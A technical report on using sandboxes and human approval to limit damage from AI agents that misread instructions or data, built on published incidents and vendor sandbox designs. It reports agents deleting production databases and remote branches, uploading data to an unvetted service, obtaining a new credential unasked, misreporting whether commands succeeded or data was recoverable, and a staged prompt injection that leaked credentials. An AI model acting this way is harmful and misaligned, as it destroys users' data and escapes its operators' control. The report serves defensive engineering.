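# Sandboxing and human approval as safeguards against AI agents that misread information

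## How an agent's misreading becomes damage, and where the two controls act

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading information and calling tools that change things outside the model, such as files, servers, user accounts and web pages. Companies use agents to write and run software, administer computer systems and sort security alerts. An agent can do harm that nobody intended by getting something wrong. It may misinterpret an instruction, draw the wrong conclusion from a line in a log, or treat a live database as a test copy. In this report, a misreading is a wrong belief that an agent forms about an instruction, a piece of evidence or the state of a system, and then acts on.

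Two controls, both decades older than language models, limit the damage. A sandbox is a restricted environment whose limits hold whatever the model decides, because software or hardware outside the model enforces them. A human checkpoint holds an action until a person approves or rejects it.

### The agent loop

At the start of each turn, the model reads its context, which contains the user's request, the model's own earlier steps and the tool outputs so far. It then decides what to do next and writes a tool call, such as an operating system command. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the output to the context for the next turn. The tool call is the only step that changes anything outside the model.

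A false belief can come from the user's request, which may be vague, or from a tool's output, which may be stale, incomplete or written by an attacker. It can also arise while the model is deciding what to do, when it fills a gap with a guess. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about safeguards for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example involving branches, the separate lines of work in a code repository. Programmers keep branches on their own machines and on a server that the whole team uses, known as the remote.

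A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The request didn't specify which copies to delete or how old a branch had to be. The agent assumed that the request included the server, and its first tool call listed the remote branches. Listing changes nothing, so a person watching would have had little reason to object. The agent then wrote a pattern to match the names it wanted and issued a command to delete every matching branch. It had misread the request from the start, but the misreading did no harm until the deletion.

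The loop does not reliably expose such an error afterwards. A delete command that succeeds returns a success message, which does not contradict the mistaken belief behind the command, so later turns build on that belief. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems in February 2026 were still poor at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

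How much damage a misreading does depends on what the agent can reach. Engineers call the most damage an action could do, given that reach, its blast radius. If this agent had been able to reach only the user's own machine, the same misreading would have lost one person some local branches, and the team would have lost nothing.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. For instance, it meets an authentication error and searches configuration files for another credential that might work. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much its action will affect, because it takes a shared resource for a test one, or a colleague's branch for its own. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text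 in material the agent reads, such as a file or a web page, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this last cause in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

This section covers harm that an agent causes because it believes something false, whether through an honest mistake or prompt injection. It excludes misaligned models, since an agent with its own goal may read everything correctly and still do harm. Overeager behaviour falls only partly within this scope. Anthropic classes an agent's deletion of remote branches as overeager, but attributes it in its incident log to "a misinterpreted instruction". Both descriptions fit, because an agent that oversteps often has a false belief about how much the user allowed. But an agent that searches for a spare credential may not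 believe anything false.

The choice of control depends partly on whether the agent's mistaken belief is innocent or planted. Honest mistakes occur at some rate and aren't aimed at gaps in the defences, whereas an attacker can reword a planted instruction and try again. Bengio and colleagues collected the figures AI developers reported for prompt injection against models released between May 2024 and August 2025, counting an attack as successful if it worked within ten attempts. The success rate fell over that period but was still relatively high at the end.

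All four causes end in a tool call, and Anthropic concludes that blocking the action is the defence against each of them. A control at that point does not depend on why the agent went wrong. But it also leaves the agent's mistaken belief in place, so a blocked agent may try to reach the same mistaken goal another way.

### The sandbox limits reach

A sandbox restricts what the agent can access, regardless of what the agent is trying to do. In the branch case, the user could have given the agent a copy of the repository and no credential for the server. The delete command would then have failed, as would any other command to the server, but the agent could still have deleted anything in the copy. If the user had wanted the remote branches deleted, the sandbox would have blocked that too. Someone would have had to give the agent access to the server, and the server would then have been protected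 only by the limits on that access. Anthropic describes sandboxing in Claude Code as safe but laborious because users must configure each new capability, and a tool that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

Computer scientists developed the idea behind sandboxing for programs that people had to run but did not trust. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, and asked how to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. He stressed that confinement is a constraint the system imposes when a program runs, not a property of the program itself. This also distinguishes a sandbox from training a model to behave better. His strictest rule, total isolation, forbade a confined program to call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical and proposed instead that if a confined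 program calls a program the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. An agent does its work through such calls, so a sandbox around the model alone achieves little if the tools it calls run outside the sandbox.

Lampson also noted that a program confined so that it cannot leak data may still fail to perform as advertised, and he saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program. An agent that misreads its instructions fails in this way. The most a sandbox can do is limit how far the consequences of the misreading spread.

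Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. The main benefit they gave was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so it is especially well suited to agents that cause harm by mistake rather than by intent. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, says that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. The reason is that an administrator who forgets to permit something legitimate will hear about it when the job fails, whereas a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed until something dangerous happens. A common application of this principle is the allowlist, a list of the only destinations, commands or actions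 that a system permits.

Saltzer and Schroeder also excluded from their definition of protection any feature that is useful only for preventing mistakes. They wrote that such features may be good enough that anyone who breaches them probably did so deliberately, but that a system with nothing else offers no security. A sandbox that stops honest mistakes can likewise fail against prompt injection if its limits depend on the agent's cooperation, for example if the agent can edit its own permission settings.

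### The human checkpoint judges the action

A checkpoint holds selected actions until a person approves or refuses them, and leaves the agent's access unchanged. In the branch case, the delete command would have waited while the user looked at it. The user knows what "clean up" was supposed to mean, and can refuse a deletion today and approve the identical command next week, when the branches really are dead. A fixed limit on the agent's access can't make that distinction. However, a checkpoint depends entirely on one person's judgement at one moment. Once approved, the command runs with all the agent's permissions. A reviewer who sees only the agent's search pattern, and not the branches that match it, can easily miss the misreading and approve the command.

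This idea also appears among the 1975 principles as separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat it. Here, the agent's decision to act is one key and the person's approval is the other. The argument holds only while the keys are separate, so it weakens if the person relies on the agent's own account of what the command does.

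Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, meaning that an action goes ahead only if a person approves it. In the looser human-on-the-loop arrangement, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both belong to a longer scale of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how operators steer underwater vehicles from a distance, ranked automation from 1 to 10, with the machine doing more of the work at each level. Later researchers added that one system can operate at several levels at once. It can gather and analyse information almost without supervision but leave a person to make the decision or carry it out. Most checkpoints for AI agents follow this pattern, letting the agent read freely and stopping it before it changes anything.

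The American Patriot missile system shows the difference between approving an action and watching for one to veto. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe its two modes in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds. Crews usually left it in automatic. The radar was known to show false targets when several batteries stood close together. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, losses that Cummings and colleagues connect with problems in the automatic mode. They argue that 15 seconds was too short to expose a false target or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

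A software agent leaves a watcher even less time to intervene. A delete command can finish in a fraction of a second, so someone who sees it happen can at best prevent the next one. Watching therefore suits actions that are slow or easy to undo. But requiring more approval is not always safer. Cummings and colleagues list problems with both too much and too little automation. With too much, operators lose track of the situation and struggle to take over when something fails. With too little, they suffer overload in routine work, boredom and complacency.

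### The case for and against each control

Bengio and colleagues reach a qualified verdict on both. They call human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications and single out fields such as finance, healthcare and policing, where a wrong decision can do serious harm. They also call it often impractical. Some systems make decisions too quickly or in too great a number for anyone to check, and people bring biases and errors that can compound those of the machine. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the habit of placing more trust in an automated system than it deserves. (Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which fits this worry without proving it, as most of the requests may well be harmless.)

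Bengio and colleagues say that sandboxing is an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do and makes agents much easier to oversee. An agent that cannot post to the internet or edit a computer's files cannot cause unexpected harm in those ways. But they say a sandbox may be unusable for jobs that consist of acting directly on the world.

These judgements are qualitative. Bengio and colleagues give no failure rate for either control, and they say there is little evidence from real use for technical safeguards in general. Human approval fails when there are too many decisions to review, and sandboxing fails when the agent has to work on live systems. Each control can still work where the other fails, which is a good reason to combine them. This fits the layered "defence-in-depth" that Bengio and colleagues suggest for safeguards whose individual limits are known. The hard cases are jobs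 that involve both many quick decisions and live systems.

Security operations are a job of this kind. A security operations centre (SOC) watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Monitoring software sends the team an alert when something looks suspicious, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the alerts and the logs behind them and makes them searchable. The first step, called triage, is to decide whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. If the attack appears real, the team takes a containment action, such as isolating a computer from the network, blocking an address or disabling an account. An agent can work at any of these points, and a misreading does different damage at each. Wrongly closing an alert leaves an intruder inside unnoticed, while wrongly ordering a containment action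 cuts off an employee or a server that had no part in an attack. Attackers also write part of what the agent reads, since logs record the file names, web requests and usernames they choose.

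## Listing what the agent could misread and what each error could cost

To limit the damage from misreadings, a team first has to work out which ones to expect and how much harm each could do. Published incidents can help it identify likely misreadings. Most come from coding and database work, where developers give agents wide access and sometimes write up what went wrong. The team can learn from these accounts how a mistake develops, but not how common mistakes are, since hardly anyone writes up the runs that went well.

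### What agents misread

An agent can misread the scope of an instruction. In the branch case from Anthropic's incident log, the agent assumed that the clean-up included the team's server, and nothing made the agent pause before running a command that is hard to reverse. Anthropic has since built an automated check that treats only what the user's words specify as authorised. Anything the agent chooses for itself needs the user's approval, so a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise a batch deletion.

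Sometimes the agent chooses the right action but the wrong target. In another case from the log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the jobs, assumed the one with the most similar name was the user's, and tried to delete it. Anthropic points out that the user may have meant a different job, and that this one could have belonged to someone else. Letting people cancel only their own jobs would protect colleagues from such a guess, but the agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's jobs.

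The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost far more because of a mistaken target in February 2026. His article *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, describes using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. He stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

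Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with an older one, which described the live systems behind his online course platform. It then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command to remove the duplicates cleanly, since Terraform had created them. But the command acted on the systems listed in the older file, so it deleted a live database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups.

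Grigorev had seen the proposal and let it run because it looked logical. He was watching, but he shared the agent's false belief. The database had no effective protection against deletion and no backup outside Terraform's control. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev has since added both protections, and he now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

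An agent can also be wrong about the result of its own last command. In July 2025, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, tried to create a folder for the product manager Anuraag Gupta and move his files into it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, a command to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last.

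In *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, Gupta, writing as anuraag2601, reports that the agent later told him it had misinterpreted its move commands as successful and that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder. Those limits were a sandbox of sorts, but they didn't protect the files inside the folder. The missing safeguard was a check that the new folder existed before the agent moved anything, or a spare copy of the files.

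Confusing a test system with a live one is especially damaging. Anthropic's log includes an agent that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live production database, but gives no further detail about what the agent believed. A better-documented case comes from PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

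Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent had been doing a routine job in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. It ran into an obstacle and deleted a storage volume on its own initiative. It seems to have treated the deletion as limited to staging, but the volume also held live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. The agent's access token also worked across environments. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion despite the agent's mistake.

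Finally, an agent can misread the authority of a text, which is how far it should believe or obey it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated safety tests for agents, includes an example involving a building permit. A summary stated that the building had passed every inspection, but the original records showed that it still needed a second fire-safety inspection and a supervisor's confirmation. The agent opened those records, reported that it had found no discrepancy, and moved the permit to its final stage. It had treated the summary as more reliable than the records behind it. The permit system lacked a rule that would have blocked the final stage while an inspection was outstanding.

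In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the same weakness by writing the misleading text. In security work, an agent that wrongly trusts a log entry could close an alert about a real attack.

### What simulated tests add

The permit case is one of 1,072 scenarios in ForesightSafety-SAGE, which covers sixteen types of risk. In each scenario, a language model plays a user who pushes the agent towards an unsafe step over up to four turns. Simulated tools return results and record what the agent does, and a separate model judges whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe. Jia and colleagues ran twelve models through every scenario twice, once with a prompt telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently and once with a prompt warning it about the risks of its own actions.

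The judges rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. The highest rate, 77.9% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, came from scenarios with misleading context, where the agent receives a false premise, an outdated record or a one-sided summary that it can check. But few of the models were close to that average. When Llama-4-Maverick was the judge, nine of the twelve models failed at least 99% of these runs, while the two Claude models failed fewer than 1%. A team therefore can't apply an average error rate for agents from such results to the model it uses.

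The warning prompt reduced unsafe behaviour in most areas, but it helped most models much less in the group of risks that includes misleading context. This is plausible, since a general reminder to be careful doesn't identify which of the agent's beliefs is false.

Jia and colleagues also assigned a primary cause to each of 170 of the unsafe runs. Context misinterpretation was the primary cause in 10 of the 12 runs with misleading context, and in all 19 of those designed to test whether the agent would misread the user's intent. It was not the primary cause of any failure in the other fourteen types of scenario. The causes therefore partly reflect how Jia and colleagues designed the scenarios, and the 10 out of 12 is weak evidence about why agents fail in ordinary work. They also warn that the counts are not failure rates. Llama-3.3-70B, the worst performer overall, accounts for 50 of the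 170 runs.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one run, a user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a plan to clear out old files, then told it to "directly remove the batch" taking up the most space and not to get stuck on item-by-item confirmation. The agent deleted the files. Jia and colleagues class this as misreading the user's intent, because the agent's role required explicit confirmation for the exact files. But the agent may equally have understood the user and broken its own rules. Pairs of human reviewers judged 160 runs, and the two reviewers agreed on whether a run was safe in only 80% of them.

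The tests show that many models will act on a claim even when contradictory evidence is available to them. Because a simulated user pressed for the wrong action, the tests don't measure how often this happens without that pressure.

### Making the inventory

An inventory starts from the agent's tools. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, sorts actions into types such as reading, writing and deleting files, running shell commands, querying databases, making network requests, using credentials and changing system settings. These types can serve as a first draft of the inventory's rows. The system also has a category for unknown actions, which is worth copying. A general-purpose tool such as a command line needs several rows because it can do almost anything the agent's account permits.

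For each tool, the team then answers four questions. The answers below are for an invented coding agent.

| Tool | What can it reach? | Can the effect be undone? | Who else is affected? | How soon would someone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files in a project folder | One copy of the code | Yes, for any version already saved in version control | Nobody, until the user shares the code | At the next test or code review |
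| Delete branches on the team's server | Every branch the credential covers | Only if someone has another copy | The whole team | When a colleague next needs the branch, perhaps weeks later |
| Change the production database | All customer records | Only from a separate backup that works | Every customer | Within minutes for a deletion, perhaps months for a wrong value |
| Send data to an outside address | Any data the agent can read | No | Anyone whose data it sends | Possibly never |

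The agent's reach has to be judged by the permissions its tool really has. PocketOS's agent was working on staging, so an inventory based on its assigned task would have missed the production database. Shared infrastructure also widens an agent's reach. Against Claude's advice to keep the two apart, Grigorev put his new website in the same Terraform setup as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

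Someone should test in advance whether an effect can be undone, because the agent's own answer is unreliable. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't reverse the deletion, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation describes a way to return an app to an earlier checkpoint, database changes included. Lemkin's posts leave it unclear what the agent believed when it deleted the data, so the case is poor evidence about misreadings. It does show that the freeze didn't block the command and that an agent can be wrong about whether lost data is recoverable.

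Grigorev made the opposite mistake and counted on backups that disappeared with the database. He now restores a copy of the database every night and runs a simple query on it to confirm that it works.

The third question is how an error could affect other people. After several outages at Amazon in early 2026, some reports blamed changes made with AI. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it, according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. But the company conceded that its systems had let one engineering team's error have a wider impact than it should have. For an inventory, that concession matters more than whether AI was to blame, because an agent with the same access could have caused the same outage.

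An error can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed, because other work builds on it. People quickly notice a missing database, but faulty code can go undetected for months. Nolan quotes David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit on an AI assistant that wrote valid-looking code based on wrong assumptions about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the database once in use.

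### Estimating the expected loss

With the inventory done, a team can make a rough estimate of what an agent's errors would cost over a given period:

**Expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × L**

N is the number of actions the agent attempts, and p is the share of them that are wrong. c is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches before they run, so 1 − c is the share that gets through. L is the average loss from each wrong action that runs.

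Suppose an agent attempts 2,000 actions in a year and 0.5% of them, or ten, are wrong. Each wrong action costs $20,000 on average if it runs. The company could add a reviewer who catches half the errors, a sandbox that cuts the average loss to $500, or both.

| Controls | Errors that run | Average loss per error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Reviewer | 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
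| Sandbox | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Both | 5 | $500 | $2,500 |

The sandbox does much better than the reviewer here, but only because of the invented numbers. To match it without a sandbox, a reviewer would have to catch 97.5% of the errors. But if the job requires the agent to change live customer records, there may be no sandbox that can reduce the loss to $500, and the reviewer becomes much more valuable. The formula also leaves out the time and money needed to run the controls. At one minute per action, reviewing all 2,000 would take about 33 hours.

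The error rate is usually the hardest number to find. A team can estimate it by checking a sample of the agent's past actions, but small samples are unreliable. If the true rate were 0.5%, about one in twenty samples of 600 actions would contain no errors. So a sample that size with no errors can't rule out the ten errors a year in the example.

The estimate also goes wrong if the reviewer mostly catches cheap errors. If nine of the ten errors would cost $1,000 each and the tenth would cost $191,000, the total is still $200,000. A reviewer who catches half of them should save $100,000 according to the formula. But if the five caught are all small, the saving is only $5,000. Grigorev's case suggests this can happen, since the most destructive command of the evening looked sensible to him.

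Rare irreversible errors are a deeper problem because an average can hide them completely. Suppose each of the ten errors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying something worth $20 million and otherwise costs nothing. The expected loss is again $200,000 a year. But the company would lose nothing in about 99 years out of 100, so the average loss in its own records would probably be zero. In the other year it would lose $20 million, which might be more than it could survive.

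The inventory should therefore list each tool's worst plausible loss alongside its average loss. A reviewer who catches half of all errors cuts the yearly chance of the $20 million loss from about 1% to 0.5%, but doesn't make the loss any smaller. A sandbox that keeps the asset out of the agent's reach prevents that loss for as long as its limits hold.

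## Building the sandbox: processes, files, network and credentials

A sandbox for an AI agent limits the processes the agent starts, the files those processes can change, the network addresses they can reach and the credentials they can use. Most of these limits rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To delete a file or open a network connection, a program has to send the kernel a request, called a system call, which the kernel can deny.

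Two mistakes show what each limit does. In the first, a hypothetical case, a coding agent asked to free up disk space mistakes a folder of research data for leftover build files and issues a command to delete it. The folder is outside the project the agent is working on.

The other mistake actually happened, and Microsoft describes it in an engineering post about Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. The agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read back the text. The screenshot was only a test image, but by the same reasoning the agent could have sent customer data to a company that nobody had vetted.

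### Processes and system calls

When an agent issues a command, the software around the model starts a process to carry it out, and that process often starts others. A single build command may launch a compiler, a package installer and dozens of scripts that the agent never named. Under Lampson's rule for confined programs, the sandbox must cover all of them.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, and every process descended from that command inherits the same limits, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Claude Code's sandbox works the same way, and Anthropic's documentation, *Sandboxing*, lists Terraform among the tools it covers.

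Grigorev's agent could therefore have run Terraform inside a sandbox. The sandbox alone would not have saved his database, because Terraform deletes cloud systems by sending requests to the cloud provider. The sandbox would have had to block those requests, which would also have stopped Terraform from building his new website.

Linux can also restrict which system calls a process may make, using a mechanism called seccomp that checks each call against a filter before the kernel acts on it. Docker, a widely used system for running software in containers, blocks about 44 calls by default, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Securely deploying AI agents*. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex can use a seccomp filter to stop programs from opening their own network connections, so that their traffic has to go through a supervised exit.

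Seccomp would not have stopped the mistaken deletion. A filter can block all deletions, but it can't block them based on the file's name, and a coding agent has to delete files regularly.

### File rules

File rules distinguish between locations. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework enforces a profile of what a process may read and write. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the disk. In Codex, Vaughan writes, bubblewrap makes the entire disk read-only, then allows writing in the workspace, the folder the agent is working in. Codex previously did this with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that confines a process to listed paths, as Willison noted in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). Landlock is now the fallback.

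The mistaken deletion fails at this layer. When the delete program tries to remove the first file of research data, the kernel blocks it because the process isn't allowed to write there, and the program returns an error. The agent may try to delete the folder another way, but the same rule applies to every command it runs inside the sandbox.

Windows had no ready-made tool that suited a coding agent, so Wiesen and his colleagues built their own. They created an artificial identity for the sandbox and gave it permission to write only in the workspace and any other folders the user had listed. Each write must pass two checks. First, the account running the command needs permission. Second, at least one identity on a short list, which includes the sandbox's own, needs permission too. In the first version, commands ran under the user's own account. The mistaken deletion would have passed the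 first check, because people may delete their own files, but it would normally have failed the second.

Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only too. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these include the folder where version control keeps the project's history and the folders that hold the agent's configuration in Codex. This keeps the agent from destroying the saved versions of code it has ruined, and from changing its configuration to loosen its own limits. Anthropic warns that a session able to write to configuration files could leave behind settings that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the agent.

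The rules for reading are much looser. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read the entire computer apart from certain denied folders, and Codex can read files almost anywhere. This is convenient because programming tools depend on files scattered across the disk, but it also lets an agent read passwords and private keys unless someone has denied access to them.

### Network rules

File rules would not have stopped the screenshot upload, since the agent was supposed to read the image. Network rules have to block the upload.

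The usual design blocks direct network access and lets traffic leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in its own network namespace, a private copy of the network settings with no route to the outside. The proxy checks the name of each requested host against an allowlist. The agent can't connect to the text-recognition service directly, and the proxy refuses to forward the request because the service isn't on the list. Microsoft rebuilt its agent with this kind of boundary, which blocks every unapproved destination.

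Wiesen shows why the limit must be enforced outside the programs it restricts. The first Windows sandbox for Codex used settings that told common tools to send their traffic to a dead address. This stopped much of the ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it only "advisory" because any program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. Many harmless programs would have done so without anyone intending to bypass the sandbox.

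The Windows firewall could enforce a real block, but it couldn't identify sandboxed commands that ran under the user's own account. OpenAI therefore created separate accounts for the sandbox, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. The drawback is that someone with administrator rights has to approve the set-up.

The network settings matter as much as the mechanism that enforces them. Codex on a developer's machine has no network access by default. If a user turns on network access but not the proxy feature, which is off by default, commands can reach any address. Claude Code asks the user whether to allow a command to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts, so the network limit depends on the user's decision unless an administrator has fixed the list in advance.

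### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced Claude Code's sandbox, explains why a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could read private keys and send them out. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by changing a start-up file that later runs outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions.

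Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that shows the danger of leaving both open. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. It looked like routine instructions from a colleague, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

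The agent mistook an attacker's instruction for its user's. Defences in the model are built around what the user wants, and the user had supplied the request, so a check for suspicious behaviour would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked. A file rule could have kept the credentials out of reach, and a network rule could have blocked the transfer whatever the agent or the employee intended.

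However, Claude Code's default settings might not have been strict enough. Commands can read most of the disk by default, so someone would have had to add the credentials folder to the denied locations. The network rule would also have needed a fixed allowlist. Without one, Claude Code would have prompted the employee, who had already trusted the message, to decide whether to permit the unfamiliar address.

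One prompt in a staged exercise can't give a general success rate for such attacks. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports success rates against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to its responses. Part of the gap between the exercise and the benchmark probably comes from how the attack reaches the model. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a web page or a file, but it has much less reason to distrust its user.

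### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox. But many of its tools have to log in to services such as code servers or cloud accounts. The usual solution is to keep the credential in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the proxy adds it before forwarding the request.

The proxy can also check the request. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the version control program holds only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks the request, for instance to make sure that it changes only the branch assigned to the session, then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to the code server. In the branch case from Anthropic's incident log, a check like this should have stopped the agent from deleting its colleagues' branches, even with a working connection to the server.

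Microsoft adopted a stricter version after an early test of Azure SRE Agent. During the test, the agent's short-lived credential for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent obtained a new one on its own initiative, with a researcher completing the login, and saved it for reuse. It could do this because the software meant to control its access was on a disk it could read.

In the new design, tools receive a placeholder instead of a credential. Each placeholder works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use, and the proxy exchanges it for a real credential only after checking all four. Without the destination check, an agent that writes its own requests could send a credential to an attacker's server. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, describes this as a weakness of general-purpose credential proxies. For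 the most sensitive services, he proposes a tool that can send only fixed kinds of request, but this limits the agent to actions its designers foresaw.

Codex takes a simpler approach in the cloud. Its environment has access to secrets while it installs the software a project needs, and the system removes those secrets before the agent starts work. This suits jobs that need a password only during set-up.

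None of these designs covers secrets that appear in the data itself. Azure SRE Agent once found a credential that a customer had stored in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. For code folders, Anthropic recommends excluding files that commonly hold credentials, even when the agent has read-only access.

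### Choosing how strong the boundary should be

Operating-system sandboxes and ordinary containers share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. gVisor adds a layer to containers that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the computer's kernel. Malicious code would have to break gVisor first, and even then it would have only limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine isolates programs further by running them in a complete operating system with its own kernel. A separate program, the hypervisor, keeps the virtual machine apart from the host computer.

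The overhead figures in this table come from Anthropic.

| | Operating-system sandbox | Container with gVisor | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | gVisor handles most system calls | Its own |
| What the agent can reach | Whatever the rules permit on the host, often including most files for reading | Only the folders and connections that the team adds | Only the folders and connections that the team adds |
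| Overhead | Very low | Almost none for pure computation, about 2 times slower for simple system calls, up to 10–200 times slower for opening and closing many files | High in general, though a lightweight machine can start in under 125 milliseconds |
| What can stay outside the boundary | Any tool that doesn't run as a sandboxed command | Remote services the agent calls | Remote services, and any part of the agent that the team leaves on the host |

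A sandbox's strength depends on its set-up as well as its type. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if set up correctly, and cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically the safer of the two. Much depends on the quality of the hypervisor and of the software that imitates hardware devices. Performance also depends on the job. A long calculation would barely slow down under gVisor, whereas a software build that opens thousands of small files could become very slow.

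### How three companies draw the boundary

Anthropic uses all three types. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a disk that lasts for one session. An agent that misreads something there can do very little damage, but it also can't access the files on the user's computer.

Claude Code needs that access because it works on a developer's own machine. At first, it could read freely but had to ask the user to approve every write, command and network connection. According to Anthropic, users developed approval fatigue within weeks, paying less attention as requests piled up. The company then added an operating-system sandbox in which Claude Code can run commands without asking.

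Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It doesn't say in the announcement how many people or commands the figure covers, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. The figure also doesn't measure harm, and a sandbox with careless rules would reduce prompts just as well.

Claude Cowork, the third product, does general office work in a folder that the user selects. Its typical user can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic runs the work in a virtual machine instead of relying on approvals. On the user's computer, the machine can access only the selected folder and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

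On a developer's machine, Codex's sandbox resembles Claude Code's, while in the cloud Codex uses isolated containers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives more cautious advice to developers of other agents. It recommends running the work in isolated computing environments, such as virtual machines, and using separate environments for users who must not share data.

Microsoft gave each Azure SRE Agent its own lightweight virtual machine, because it didn't want code written by a model to share a kernel with anything else. It has also begun to build sandboxing into Windows. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers write one set of rules and apply it to several kinds of sandbox. Some confine a single process, others give the agent its own user account and session, and lightweight virtual machines are due later. In August 2026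 the product was still an early preview, and Microsoft warned that some of the rules the product generated were too permissive and that developers shouldn't yet treat any of its configurations as a security boundary.

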